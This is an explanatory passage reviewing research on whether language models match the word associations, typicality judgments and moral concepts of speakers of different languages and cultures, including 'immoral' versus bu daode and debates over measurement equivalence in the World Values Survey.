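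Raising the temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often, but no model reached the human combination of common and rare responses at any temperature. At the highest temperature in the study, Mistral came close to human variety, with 33.8 responses per cue, but its typicality fell from 1.50 to 0.63. Qwen still gave only 2.6 responses per cue.

A model can still reproduce much of the broader structure of human word associations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that human and model networks shared fewer than half of their words, but that the words fell into similar groups more often than expected by chance. In work by Xiao and colleagues, summarised by Rodriguez and colleagues, the larger models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B gave less varied associations than people, but networks built from those associations predicted human judgments of relatedness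 nearly as well as the human network did.

The lost variety matters for transfer because speakers of the same language rarely all give the same response. A model that gives only the most common response in a mixed sample of English speakers will tend to give the largest group's response. Its responses will leave out associations that are common in Singapore or Dublin but rare in the whole sample, even if the model has learned them.

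### Four groups of speakers

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used word associations to test transfer directly. They took 881 cue words that the English and Chinese norms share and compared models with four groups: people in the United States, in the United Kingdom, in Australia and New Zealand, and in China. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A higher score means that the model's associations agree better with those that the group's members gave. On the version of the score that considers the top 20 associations, Llama's results were:

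| Group | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| United States | 42.5 |
| United Kingdom | 35.9 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 33.7 |
| China | 24.0 |

Llama's score for China is a little over half its score for the United States. Dai and colleagues conclude that current models favour Western associations, especially American ones. Having a Chinese developer does not seem to be enough to prevent this, which fits Luther and Brown's finding that DeepSeek's models had trouble matching Chinese survey answers.

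Language alone can't explain the scores. The gap between the United States and China is 18.5 points, but the gap between the United States and Australia and New Zealand, which also speak English, is 8.8 points, almost half as large. "Aligned with English speakers" is therefore too loose a description of Llama, which matches English speakers in the United States noticeably better than those in Australia and New Zealand.

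Some of these differences must be real, because people in different places associate different things with the same English words. In Siew's research, North Americans responded to "shag" with "carpet", "sex" and "hair", while speakers of Singapore English responded with "tired", "exhausted" and *sian*, a local word for bored or weary. A model that gives the North American responses has learned English well, but not the English spoken in Singapore.

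However, part of the gap within English may be an artefact of sample size, because the four groups differ greatly in their number of respondents. If one person in 20 would give a certain word in response to a cue, that word has over a 99% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100 people, but only about a 40% chance in a sample of ten. Ten people also give at most 30 responses, so a top-20 list would include many words that only one person mentioned. That noise would lower a model's score against the smaller sample.

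The same argument probably doesn't explain the low score for China. About 100 people responded to each English cue, split among the three English-speaking groups, so at most one group can have more than 50 respondents per cue. Aeschbach and colleagues drew 55 respondents for each of 5,877 cues from the Mandarin norms. If the British and Australasian lists are noisier than the Chinese one, correcting for noise would raise their scores more than China's and widen the gap.

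Translation could have the opposite effect. The American, British and Australasian groups responded to the same English words, but the Chinese group responded to Chinese words that the researchers had to pair with them. The 41-language comparison found that translation equivalents often have rather different neighbours in text, so some of the 18.5 points may reflect imperfect word pairs. A model that handled both languages perfectly would have trouble only if the test used one list of associations for both.

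The comparison lacks a human baseline, which is the most important thing needed to interpret Llama's score of 24.0 against the Chinese lists. Researchers could put a random half of the American respondents in the model's place and score them against the other half, then against the British and the Chinese, using equally large samples so that noise affected all the scores alike. If the Americans scored about 24 against the Chinese lists, Llama's result would be what one would expect from any American. If they scored only 15, Llama would have learned something about Chinese associations, despite its low score.

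The average over 881 words may also hide large differences between kinds of words. In text, number words agree across languages much better than value words, so a model could match speakers well on "seven" and badly on "freedom" and still get a middling score.

Both models are also far behind the current ones, and researchers in this area have been slow to adopt newer models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (November 2026) still uses Abramski and colleagues' associations from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The differences between models in Rodriguez and colleagues' study suggest that larger models give responses that are closer to the most common human ones but less varied. If that also holds for newer models, their scores may rise for the group whose associations they match best, while the gap to other groups stays the same or grows.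 This is a guess, and rerunning the test on the 881 cues with newer models would settle it.

### Steering a model towards a culture

Dai and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with a method called CultureSteer, which changes the model's internal representations instead of relying on cultural prompting. These representations are lists of numbers, like word embeddings, that determine which words the model is likely to produce next. CultureSteer shifts the numbers in a direction that reflects a particular group's associations, so the same cue leads to different responses depending on the culture.

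According to Dai and colleagues, their steering method substantially improved the model's match with the different groups and did better than prompting. But some of the gain over prompting could come from learning how people approach the task, including how often they give a synonym, an opposite or a word that follows the cue in a common phrase. Training on human associations teaches a model these habits, which would raise its scores for every group even if it learned nothing about the differences between them. Isolating the cultural part requires comparing the steered model with one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning raised a score by six points and steering raised it by ten, only the additional four points could be due to steering.

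Testing a model steered towards China on both the Chinese and American lists would be even more informative. It should improve on the Chinese lists and get worse, or at least improve less, on the American ones. If it improved equally on both, it would have become better at word association without becoming more Chinese.

Dai and colleagues also tried the method on World Values Survey questions and on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and report improvements on such tasks. Neither involves listing associations, so practice at listing them is less likely to explain the gain.

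### Typical examples in five European languages

When asked to list birds, people name "robin" sooner and more often than "penguin". Such differences in typicality are another part of conceptual structure. *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) compared typicality for people and GPT-4o-mini in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. The human data came from five earlier studies in which people named as many members of a category as they could. The comparison covered eight categories, including animals, fruits, professions and vehicles. Gupta and colleagues prompted the model in each language to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country and rate how typical each item was. They then correlated the model's rankings with the human ones.

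The match was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. The amount of training text doesn't explain this order well. By one estimate, the training data of the closely related GPT-4o is 28% English, 2.9% French and 2.8% Spanish, yet the match was slightly higher for French than for English and much higher than for Spanish.

The correlation between English and French speakers was 0.71, and between English and Spanish speakers 0.63. If GPT-4o-mini had learned only the English pattern, its expected correlation with another group would be its correlation with English speakers (0.69) multiplied by that group's correlation with English speakers. For Spanish speakers this gives 0.43, close to the observed 0.44. For French speakers it gives 0.49, well below the observed 0.74, and the partial correlation controlling for English speakers is also about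 0.49. This rough calculation suggests that the model shares something with French speakers that English speakers don't account for, but it doesn't suggest the same for Spanish speakers.

The calculation is rough because the figures come from different lists of items. Gupta and colleagues used every item people had named for comparisons within a language, but only the items common to all five studies for comparisons between languages, which left 15 animals and six vehicles. Differences in method could also explain some of the advantage of French, since the French and American researchers both tested adults and allowed 30 seconds per category, while the Spanish researchers allowed 60.

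The German and Portuguese data are weaker still. Only 20 people supplied the German norms, with no time limit. The Portuguese norms came from children in three age groups, the youngest three to four years old, but Gupta and colleagues asked the model to answer as an adult. A child may name "lion" before "cow" because they have seen more animals in picture books than on farms. The score of 0.17 is therefore not evidence that the model matches Portuguese-speaking adults poorly.

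One result suggests that GPT-4o-mini carries the English pattern into other languages. When prompted in German or Spanish, it agreed with English speakers at more than 0.58, higher than its agreement with German or Spanish speakers. This comparison is also uncertain because the lists of items differed, but the result is what one would expect if the model applied one set of typical examples to several languages.

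The separate categories give mixed support. For fruits, the model's rankings in different languages typically correlated at 0.89, while people's correlated at 0.42. For musical instruments, the figures were 0.81 and 0.41. The model may be understating real differences between countries, although noise would also reduce the agreement between people. For clothes and sports, people agreed across languages more than the model did. Human agreement can also be misleading, because "football" ranks high in both the United States and Europe but refers to different sports.

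### Emotion words in Slovene

The categories in that study are mostly concrete. Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, studied emotionally loaded words in Slovene, which has just over two million speakers. They took the 20 most positive and 20 most negative cues from the Slovene norms, including several value words such as *resnica* (truth), *svoboda* (freedom) and *nasilje* (violence). The title comes from one person's response to *resnica*, *ni plenica* ("no diaper"), which rhymes with it in Slovene.

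Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and GaMS-9B, a model with extra training in Slovene, each gave three associations to each of 40 cues. About 23% of Claude's responses matched human ones, compared with 18% for Llama and 14% for GaMS. Vintar and Javoršek note that the overlap between people typically doesn't exceed 40%, so Claude reached more than half of the human level. The ranking of the models is less certain, because the percentages correspond to only 28, 22 and 17 matches out of 120 responses per model, and a different set of cues could easily change the order. It is too early to conclude that extra Slovene training doesn't help, especially as GaMS is much smaller than Llama.

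The models' responses also differed from people's in emotional tone. Vintar and Javoršek looked up each response in a Slovene lexicon that rates words from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). After negative cues, people's responses averaged 0.37, while the models' averaged between 0.25 and 0.29. After positive cues, people's responses averaged 0.73, Llama's and Claude's averaged 0.78, and those from GaMS averaged slightly below 0.73.

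Vintar and Javoršek suggest that this is because people often respond with an opposite, which pulls the average back towards the middle, and the models almost never do. The models also kept closer to the cue's dictionary meaning. After *nevaren* (dangerous), models gave words such as "risky" and "hazardous", while people gave "man", "dog" and "human being". For a value word, responses like people's are more revealing because they show what people have in mind when they disapprove. A list of correct Slovene synonyms could still miss whom or what Slovenes consider dangerous.

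This weakness may have little to do with Slovene. The study had no English-speaking group for comparison. Vintar and Javoršek also cite earlier work that found a similar exaggeration in English. In that work, people's responses to "man" and "woman" showed traces of gender stereotypes, such as "strong" and "beauty". Mistral's were openly stereotyped and included "job", "career" and "computer" for "man" and "makeup", "hair" and "fashion" for "woman".

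## What counts as "immoral" in English, Chinese and Mongolian

Slovenes' associations with the word "dangerous" showed who and what they had in mind. Psychologists have studied "immoral" more directly by asking speakers of several languages which acts the word applies to.

*Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) reports how about 610 university students completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Students in Vancouver and Melbourne wrote in English, and those in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing wrote in Chinese. The Chinese sentence used *mei daode*, a close variant of *bu daode*, the standard translation of "immoral". The paper sorts the 1,259 examples into 46 categories. Stealing was among the ten most common in every city. Killing was in the top ten in Vancouver and Melbourne, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. In Shanghai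 the two most common examples were littering and spitting in the street.

The frequencies of the 46 categories correlated at 0.89 between Vancouver and Melbourne, but at less than 0.1 between Shanghai and either city. Shanghai and Beijing correlated at only 0.46, so a model that matched Beijing students perfectly would still match Shanghai students only moderately well. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that civilised behaviour depends on the social setting, so violations of it vary more than serious harm does.

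Students in Hong Kong and mainland China answered the same Chinese question, with the same word for "immoral", but tended to think of different acts. The Hong Kong students' examples correlated at 0.40 and 0.58 with those from the two Western cities, and at only 0.15 and 0.22 with those from the mainland cities.

The first examples that come to mind don't show everything a word covers. In a second study, 480 students therefore sorted 26 acts into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". The percentages choosing "immoral" included:

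| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Casual sex with many people | 17% | 76% | 64% |
| Disrespecting one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |

The other 58% of Beijing students all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", so they did not think killing was acceptable. An English speaker might similarly refuse to call a murder "naughty", because the word is too weak.

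### Harmful or uncivilised

In a third study, Buchtel and colleagues tested what separates "immoral" acts from those that are merely wrong. They had 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese sort the same 26 acts and rate how harmful and uncivilised each was on six-point scales. Americans rated the acts they called immoral 1.65 points more harmful than the other wrong acts, but only 0.69 points more uncivilised. Chinese participants showed the reverse pattern, with differences of 0.36 for harm and 0.84 for incivility.

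The same pattern appears across the 26 acts. The share of Americans who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with how harmful Americans thought it was. The share of Chinese participants who called an act *bu daode* correlated at only 0.27 with how harmful they thought it was, but at 0.83 with how uncivilised they thought it was.

The two groups' ratings of harm correlated at 0.80, but their use of "immoral" and *bu daode* correlated at only 0.24. A model that gave exactly the American answers in both English and Chinese would therefore match Chinese speakers well on harm but poorly on immorality. If the model's answers correlated at 0.9 with the Americans' instead, their correlation with the Chinese use of *bu daode* could be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.64.

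To fix this, the model would need to learn both that *bu daode* means something like "uncivilised" and what Chinese speakers consider uncivilised. American and Chinese ratings of incivility correlated at only 0.14, and the American ratings predicted the Chinese use of *bu daode* equally poorly.

These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 26 acts. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.24 runs from −0.17 to 0.57. Random error in the answers is probably not the main reason this correlation is low, since the percentages within each culture changed by only five or six points on average between the second and third studies. The choice of acts matters more. Each act was a common example in at least one city, so the list includes many on which the groups were likely to differ and no innocent ones. Adding "eating lunch" and "helping a neighbour" would raise the agreement,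 just as including both tools and reptiles does in studies of concrete concepts.

Buchtel and colleagues attribute the Chinese pattern to Confucian ethics, in which people develop good character through everyday courtesy and respect, while the law deals with serious crimes. This explanation is plausible, but the three studies did not test it.

### Looking for a better translation

In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) asked 60 Americans to list at least five "immoral" acts and 57 mainland Chinese to list at least five *bu daode* ones. Killing was the most common American answer, given by 82%, but only one Chinese participant mentioned it. The most common Chinese answers were being loud in public (49%), littering (47%) and spitting (42%). Another Chinese word may match "immoral" better.

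Other participants listed acts that were "uncultured" or, in Chinese, *bu wenming*. Seven of the ten most common *bu wenming* acts were also among the ten most common *bu daode* acts. In English, the "uncultured" and "immoral" lists shared only stealing. The choice of "uncultured" may have exaggerated this contrast, because the word made Americans think of farting, burping and picking one's nose. A word like "inconsiderate" might have overlapped more with "immoral".

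The team also tried *bu lunli*, roughly "unethical", and *bu hefa*, "illegal", and collected a list for the Lithuanian word *amoralu*. The last column below shows how many acts each top ten shares with the American "immoral" list.

| Word | Most common answers | Shared with American top ten |
|---|---|---|
| *bu daode* (immoral) | being loud, littering, spitting | 2 |
| *bu lunli* (unethical) | insulting, fighting | 2 |
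| *bu hefa* (illegal) | stealing, rape, killing | 4 |
| *amoralu* (immoral, Lithuanian) | lying, stealing, killing | 6 |

The closest Chinese list is the one for "illegal", which is a different concept, since an act can be immoral but legal. Dranseika and colleagues conclude that none of the three Chinese words is an adequate translation. But the English pattern also occurs elsewhere. A model that applied it would do much better in Lithuanian than in Chinese, so transfer has to be tested separately for each language.

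Mongolian is a particularly useful test because its word for "moral" began as a translation. Early in the Soviet era, Mongolians coined *yos surtakhuun* to express the European idea, which reached them through Russian. *Yos* covers rules, customs and etiquette, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "those things that have been taught". Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked 95 people, mostly students, to list acts that were *yos surtakhuun* or its opposite. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

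Among the 49 Mongolians who listed immoral acts, the most common answer was disrespect (33%), followed by lying and by being a burden or nuisance to others (16% each). Only two people mentioned killing. Respect was also the most common answer for moral acts (41%), but it was almost absent from the American and Chinese lists. In Mongolia, respect is a broad idea that extends to the natural environment, and one of Berniūnas's Mongolian friends described lying as a form of disrespect.

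The Mongolian lists averaged three items, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. Because each person gave so few answers, the absence of an act means less than it does in the American lists. Respect still came first by a wide margin. The word was coined to translate the European concept, but it had taken on different typical examples.

### From dictionary to mistake

These studies suggest a simple argument about language models:

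1. Dictionaries and bilingual speakers treat "immoral" and *bu daode* as equivalents.
2. English and Chinese speakers apply the two words to different acts.
3. A model has learned the English concept and uses it for both words.
4. The model will therefore misjudge which acts Chinese speakers call *bu daode*.

The evidence for the first premise is excellent. When Buchtel and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and the other wrote a variation of it. Another 31 all preferred *bu daode* to a word that also means "evil". The second premise is well supported for mainland China, but less so for Hong Kong.

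The third is an assumption. A multilingual model is trained on a great deal of Chinese text, and could learn from it that people call queue-jumpers *bu daode*, just as simple embeddings learned that *beau* appears in French words for relatives. From the human studies, we can predict what mistakes a model will make if it carries the English concept over, but not whether it does. Finding out requires asking the model about the same acts in each language.

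### Do people disagree, or only use different words?

One objection is that these studies are about vocabulary. Chinese speakers may condemn murder as strongly as anyone but use another word for it. If so, a model's moral judgments could match theirs even if it misused *bu daode*, which would be a much smaller failure of alignment.

Researchers can separate the two possibilities by asking about the acts without using the disputed word. *Beyond the Moral Domain* (Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika, 2019) did this with 566 students in Shenyang, in north-eastern China. Each student read three short scenarios and said whether the act in each was wrong. They then said whether it would still be wrong if their society and the people they respected accepted it, and if it took place in a country where everyone accepted it. The test comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who argued that people everywhere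 distinguish breaches of convention, such as eating with one's hands, from moral wrongs, such as hitting, which they see as wrong whatever anyone decides.

The objection is right about harm. Of the students who read each scenario, 95% held that laughing at a disabled person was wrong in all three senses, and 91% held the same about killing a squirrel. But so did 87% about spitting, 67% about cursing and 48% about being loud on a bus. Across all the scenarios, how uncultured students thought an act was predicted these judgments best, followed by harm. *Moralization East and West*, which gave a similar task to Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants, found that only the Chinese strongly condemned uncultured behaviour in this way. Part of the difference therefore remains even when the word *daode* isn't mentioned.

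Mongolian evidence gives the objection more support. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) asked 266 students similar questions. About 80% said that hitting and insulting someone were wrong whatever a trusted authority said, and even in a country that accepted them. For two breaches of etiquette, the figures were 44% and 56%. The students distinguished harm from bad manners, even though the Mongolian word for "moral" covers both.

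This also weakens a broader argument by the philosopher Edouard Machery, which Berniūnas cites, as do Dranseika and colleagues. Machery holds that if the distinction between moral and other norms were basic to human thought, every language would have words for it. The Mongolian results suggest that people can draw much of the distinction without a word for it.

None of these studies establishes how serious people think the acts are. Someone can believe that jumping a queue is wrong in every country and still consider it trivial. Buchtel and colleagues note that it would be strange if Chinese people shunned a murderer less than someone who spits, and that Chinese law punishes murder with death. Researchers could test this better by asking speakers of each language how bad the same acts are, what punishment each act deserves and whether one should avoid the person who did it. If the languages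 differ only in which acts the word "immoral" covers, the groups should agree on these questions about as much as they agreed on harm. If their judgments also differ, Chinese participants should rate spitting and littering as worse, relative to theft, than Americans do.

Researchers could ask a model the same questions, and separately ask whether each act is *bu daode*. If the model agreed with Chinese speakers about how serious the acts are but not about which ones are *bu daode*, that would suggest a problem of vocabulary. This could still matter, for instance if someone translated an instruction to avoid "immoral" behaviour into Chinese.

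### Asking about separate moral concerns

Questionnaires can avoid relying on one disputed word by asking about many specific concerns. The best-known of these is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, based on a theory that morality rests on distinct concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each concern has its own group of items, and answers within a group should correlate.

Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika cite a replication of the original questionnaire that failed to recover the five groups across cultures, although another analysis was more favourable. They also cite a Chinese study in which the more concrete statements represented their foundations less well. Their own scenarios, which came partly from a set that other researchers had developed with Americans, had a similar problem. For example, only 5% of the Shenyang students firmly condemned wearing revealing clothes,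 which was meant to represent impurity.

In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised version, the MFQ-2. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, Atari wanted a measure based on a diverse sample instead of mainly Western ones. The team studied 25 populations and replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they deserve). The change matters for translating "fair", because two people can both value fairness while one wants equal shares and the other wants larger shares for those who worked harder.

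According to the summary of the main results in Howard, Su and Fraser's *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the populations endorsed care, equality and proportionality to fairly similar degrees and differed most on authority, loyalty and purity. Purity was more important outside WEIRD countries.

How the foundations relate to each other also varied. Researchers often group care and fairness as concerns about individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as concerns that bind groups together. Atari and colleagues' results suggest that this grouping may not apply everywhere. A model could therefore estimate correctly how much people in a country value loyalty and purity on average, and still be wrong about whether people who value one also tend to value the other.

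Similar average scores also don't show that people apply a moral concern to the same acts. Mongolians and Americans could value care equally but disagree about whether bothering someone with a trivial question violates it. Average scores are comparable only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in each group (measurement equivalence).

Howard and colleagues found a further problem when they compared the MFQ-2 with the World Values Survey, which was not built around moral foundations. Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) assigned the World Values Survey's questions to foundations, and at least two of them agreed for 88 of the 239 questions. The two surveys ranked 15 countries similarly on loyalty, authority and purity, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. For the other foundations, including care, the correlations were weak or negative. A negative correlation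 means that countries with high scores in one survey tend to have low scores in the other.

The reason may be that people in these countries understand care differently, but there are simpler explanations. Care varied relatively little between populations in Atari and colleagues' data, so small errors could easily change the order of 15 countries. The models may also have matched care with questions that don't measure it well. Human annotators largely agreed with the models' labels, but survey respondents may still have understood the questions differently.

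Whatever the cause, a model could match countries' care scores in one survey but not in the other. Howard and colleagues therefore dropped the foundations that didn't match across the two surveys before comparing AI models with people. Leaving out care is a particular problem for English speakers, because harm is the concern most closely tied to their use of "immoral".

The mismatch is consistent with the correlation of 0.80 between American and Chinese ratings of harm. People in two countries can agree that stealing is more harmful than spitting, even if two surveys give conflicting results about which country cares more about harm overall. A study of transfer has to specify whether a model should match how people rank acts by harm or how much they care about harm overall.

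### When models agree with each other

When good human data is lacking, researchers may compare models with one another instead. *Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models* (Wan and Yu, 2026) compares English translations of the Four Books, the core texts of Confucianism, by ChatGPT-5, Google Translate, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ernie Bot-5. These texts contain value words that are hard to translate, such as *ren* (benevolence), *yi* (righteousness) and *li* (ritual propriety).

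Each system translated the texts one sentence at a time. Wan and Yu turned every English translation into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity for each of the six pairs of systems. For each of 20 Confucian terms, they averaged the similarities over the sentences containing that term. All 20 averages exceeded 0.73. The systems agreed more on terms with a clear reference than on abstract terms that allow more interpretation.

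Wan and Yu caution that this measures agreement, not accuracy. Each score covers a whole sentence, so two translations can score highly even if one has "benevolence" and the other "humaneness". More importantly, the comparison uses only English texts, not Chinese readers' judgments. The systems may agree because they have all learned the meaning of *ren*, or because they learned from the same earlier English translations and dictionaries. If they share a mistake, they will agree on that too. Including two systems from Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, does not rule out the second explanation, because their models also learn from English text.

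Researchers could test whether models understand *li* as Chinese readers do by describing everyday situations in Chinese and asking both readers and models which ones show a lack of *li*. They would also need to measure how much the readers agree, since modern readers may differ over a term from texts more than two thousand years old.

The case of "immoral" shows that agreement on a translation can be weak evidence that people use the two words alike. Nearly all of Buchtel and colleagues' bilingual students translated it as *bu daode*, and four AI systems would probably do the same. Yet Americans' use of "immoral" and Chinese speakers' use of *bu daode* correlated at only 0.24.

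## The dispute over comparing values across countries

Studies that compare language models with people use the World Values Survey more than any other survey. It has covered about 100 countries, and it asks many specific questions instead of relying on one word such as "immoral". But political scientists have argued for a decade over whether a score on its questions means the same thing in Sweden as in Pakistan. If it doesn't, a model that reproduces Pakistan's score may only have matched an artifact of the questionnaire rather than people's values.

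### From a hidden value to an answer

A survey doesn't record how tolerant of divorce a person is, only which number that person picks on a scale, say from 1 to 10. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, analyses the World Values Survey with the standard model of how the two are connected:

answer = intercept + loading × hidden value + error

In symbols, this is y = τ + λη + ε. The hidden value, η, is the person's actual tolerance. The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises when the hidden value rises by one unit. The intercept, τ, is the average answer of people whose hidden value is zero. The error, ε, covers passing influences such as mood or a misread question. Every question has its own loading and intercept, and both can differ between countries.

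Suppose that people in two countries are equally tolerant of divorce, with an average hidden value of 4, and that the loading is 1 in both. In the first country the intercept is 2, so the average answer is 2 + 1 × 4 = 6. In the second, the translators chose a milder word for "acceptable", which raises the intercept to 2.5 and the average answer to 6.5. The average answers differ by half a point although the values are the same. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it averages out the error but doesn't change the intercept.

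Unequal loadings cause a different problem. Suppose that young people are 2 units higher than old people on the hidden value in both countries, but the loading is 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, perhaps because the translated question is vaguer. Their answers then differ by 2 points in the first country and 1 point in the second. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the generation gap is half as large in the second country.

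Methodologists distinguish three levels of measurement equivalence according to how much of the model the groups share.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which hidden value | Whether the value has the same structure, but not scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences within groups, such as a generation gap, and how the value varies with other things |
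| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The average scores of the groups |

Researchers usually test the levels in order, fitting the model to each country separately, then forcing the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well. At each step, they check how much worse the model fits the answers. The cutoff for an acceptable loss of fit is partly a matter of convention. According to *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (Sokolov, 2021), a popular rule tolerates a drop of 0.01 in one index of fit, but it comes from simulations with only two groups. Some methodologists would accept 0.02 when there are more than ten groups.

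Comparing a model's average answers with a country's requires scalar equivalence, meaning that the same score reflects the same level of a value in both. Nothing guarantees this, because the model may use a ten-point scale differently from any group of people. Conceptual alignment requires less because it concerns how concepts relate to each other. But the questions must still reflect the same value in each group, and critics of the World Values Survey doubt even that.

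### The emancipative values index

The political scientist Christian Welzel designed the emancipative values index to measure how much people want "an existence free from domination". It combines 12 questions from the World Values Survey in four groups:

- **Autonomy:** whether independence and imagination are desirable qualities in children, and obedience is not.
- **Choice:** how acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are.
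- **Equality:** whether education matters more for boys, men should come first when jobs are scarce, and men make better political leaders.
- **Voice:** how much priority to give to free speech and to people having more say in government, at work and in their communities.

A country's score on the index is a simple average of its respondents' answers. The index grew out of Ronald Inglehart's theory of modernisation, which holds that people care more about freedom once they are prosperous and secure. The theory assumes that these values mean the same thing in every culture, though people hold them more strongly in some cultures than in others.

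Alemán and Woods tested this assumption in 2016, using the survey's data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that its value scores are mostly not comparable, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". They conceded that Welzel's newer index might be getting closer to concepts that are coherent across the world. Sokolov points out, however, that their test used only 11 of the 12 questions and two of the four groups, and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones. For three of those zones, they had data from only one country each.

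In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls that he and Hermann Dülmer tried a similar test on self-expression values, an older index from which the emancipative values index developed. The countries differed so much that the statistical model never reached a solution.

Welzel and Inglehart (2016) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that the critics were applying the wrong standard. Welzel and Inglehart had long acknowledged that answers to the questions correlate only weakly among individuals in many countries. But they designed the index to describe societies, and they argued that a pattern among country averages is real even if it is weak among individuals.

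Welzel and Inglehart also argued that the questions do not have to reflect a single underlying value. The index works like a decathlon score, which adds up ten events whether or not good sprinters also throw the javelin well. Methodologists call such a measure "formative", as opposed to a "reflective" measure, whose questions all reflect the same hidden value. Welzel and Inglehart argued that a formative measure should be judged by how well it predicts other things. They reported that their value measures explain 60% to 80% of the differences between countries in areas such as economic development and the performance of institutions. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply that Rudnev published, Welzel complained that scholars who insist on internal coherence disqualify measures despite such powerful links.

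### A fuller test

Sokolov repeated the test with all 12 questions and all ten zones, using interviews from 2010 to 2014. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or too weak to distinguish from zero. The pattern of loadings differed even among the three zones with the most developed Western countries, where, according to Welzel, the index should work best. The index therefore lacked configural equivalence, the weakest level of measurement equivalence.

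Sokolov also argued that a country average is less trustworthy than Welzel and Inglehart suppose. Averaging removes errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that everyone in a country shares, such as the effect of the milder word for "acceptable". For example, if people in one country prefer the ends of a four-point scale and people in another avoid them, two equally favourable populations could average close to 4 and close to 3. Sokolov notes that real differences in such habits are often small. Shared errors also tend to push answers to several questions in the same direction, which makes the questions' averages correlate across countries. In a simulation, shared errors easily made the correlation between countries twice as strong as the one between individuals.

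Treating the index as formative, a total of separate components like a decathlon score, doesn't solve this problem, because totals are comparable only if each component is measured on the same scale in every country. Sokolov also doubts that the index is formative. If the next survey left out one of the index's four groups of questions, researchers would probably still use the other three to estimate how emancipative a country is. This suggests that they regard the groups as interchangeable signs of one value.

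Another, simpler explanation for the index's success at prediction is that most of its predictive power comes from two of its four components. Across about 60 countries, the index correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how effective a country's democracy is. The "choice" questions alone correlated at 0.81 and the "equality" questions at 0.73, compared with 0.58 for "voice" and 0.57 for "autonomy". Together, choice and equality explained 66% of the variation in effective democracy, nearly as much as the 69% for the whole index. Once either was included in the calculation, voice added nothing that Sokolov could distinguish from chance.

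Sokolov's most useful result is that the "choice" questions did pass, though only on a less strict test that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts. They passed both across the ten zones and across all the countries in the survey. Sokolov suggests that this is because nearly every traditional society had firm norms about divorce, abortion and homosexuality, whereas political liberty is a more abstract, Western idea. If so, a study of transfer can compare countries more reliably by asking about particular acts than by asking about "freedom". The Chinese and Mongolian studies of "immoral" also found more agreement when researchers asked about harmful acts without using that word.

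Even "choice" had shared errors. Its country averages correlated at −0.50 with people's willingness to fight for their country, and this weakened to −0.44 when Sokolov corrected for measurement error. The correction made little practical difference here, and Sokolov doesn't claim that all earlier findings based on the full index are wrong.

Sokolov also accepts that a measure can be meaningful when it records only how far a country's answers are from a liberal ideal, which is how Welzel and Inglehart describe the index. Their description is a large concession where conceptual alignment is concerned, because people in two countries can be equally far from that ideal without relating freedom, family and obedience to each other in the same way. A model could match both countries' index scores without having learned anything about how people there relate these concepts.

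### Does a failed test show a difference in meaning?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues made a stronger argument in *Non-Invariance?* (2021). They attribute much of the failure to scales that have a lowest and a highest answer. When nearly everyone in a country answers close to one end, the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly across questions. The loadings then look low or irregular even if people fully understand every question.

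An example with yes-or-no questions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in one country 50% of people accept divorce and the same 50% accept abortion, so the two answers correlate perfectly. In another country 50% accept divorce but only 5% accept abortion, and everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. These answers are as consistent as the percentages allow, but their correlation is only 0.23. A test of equivalence based on these correlations would show a large difference between the countries, and none of it would come from the meaning of "abortion" or "divorce".

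This arithmetic works the same way in every culture, so Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test is not good evidence that cultures understand a question differently. The problem is also worst for values that differ greatly between countries, which matter most in a comparison, because some countries' scores will be near the end of the scale.

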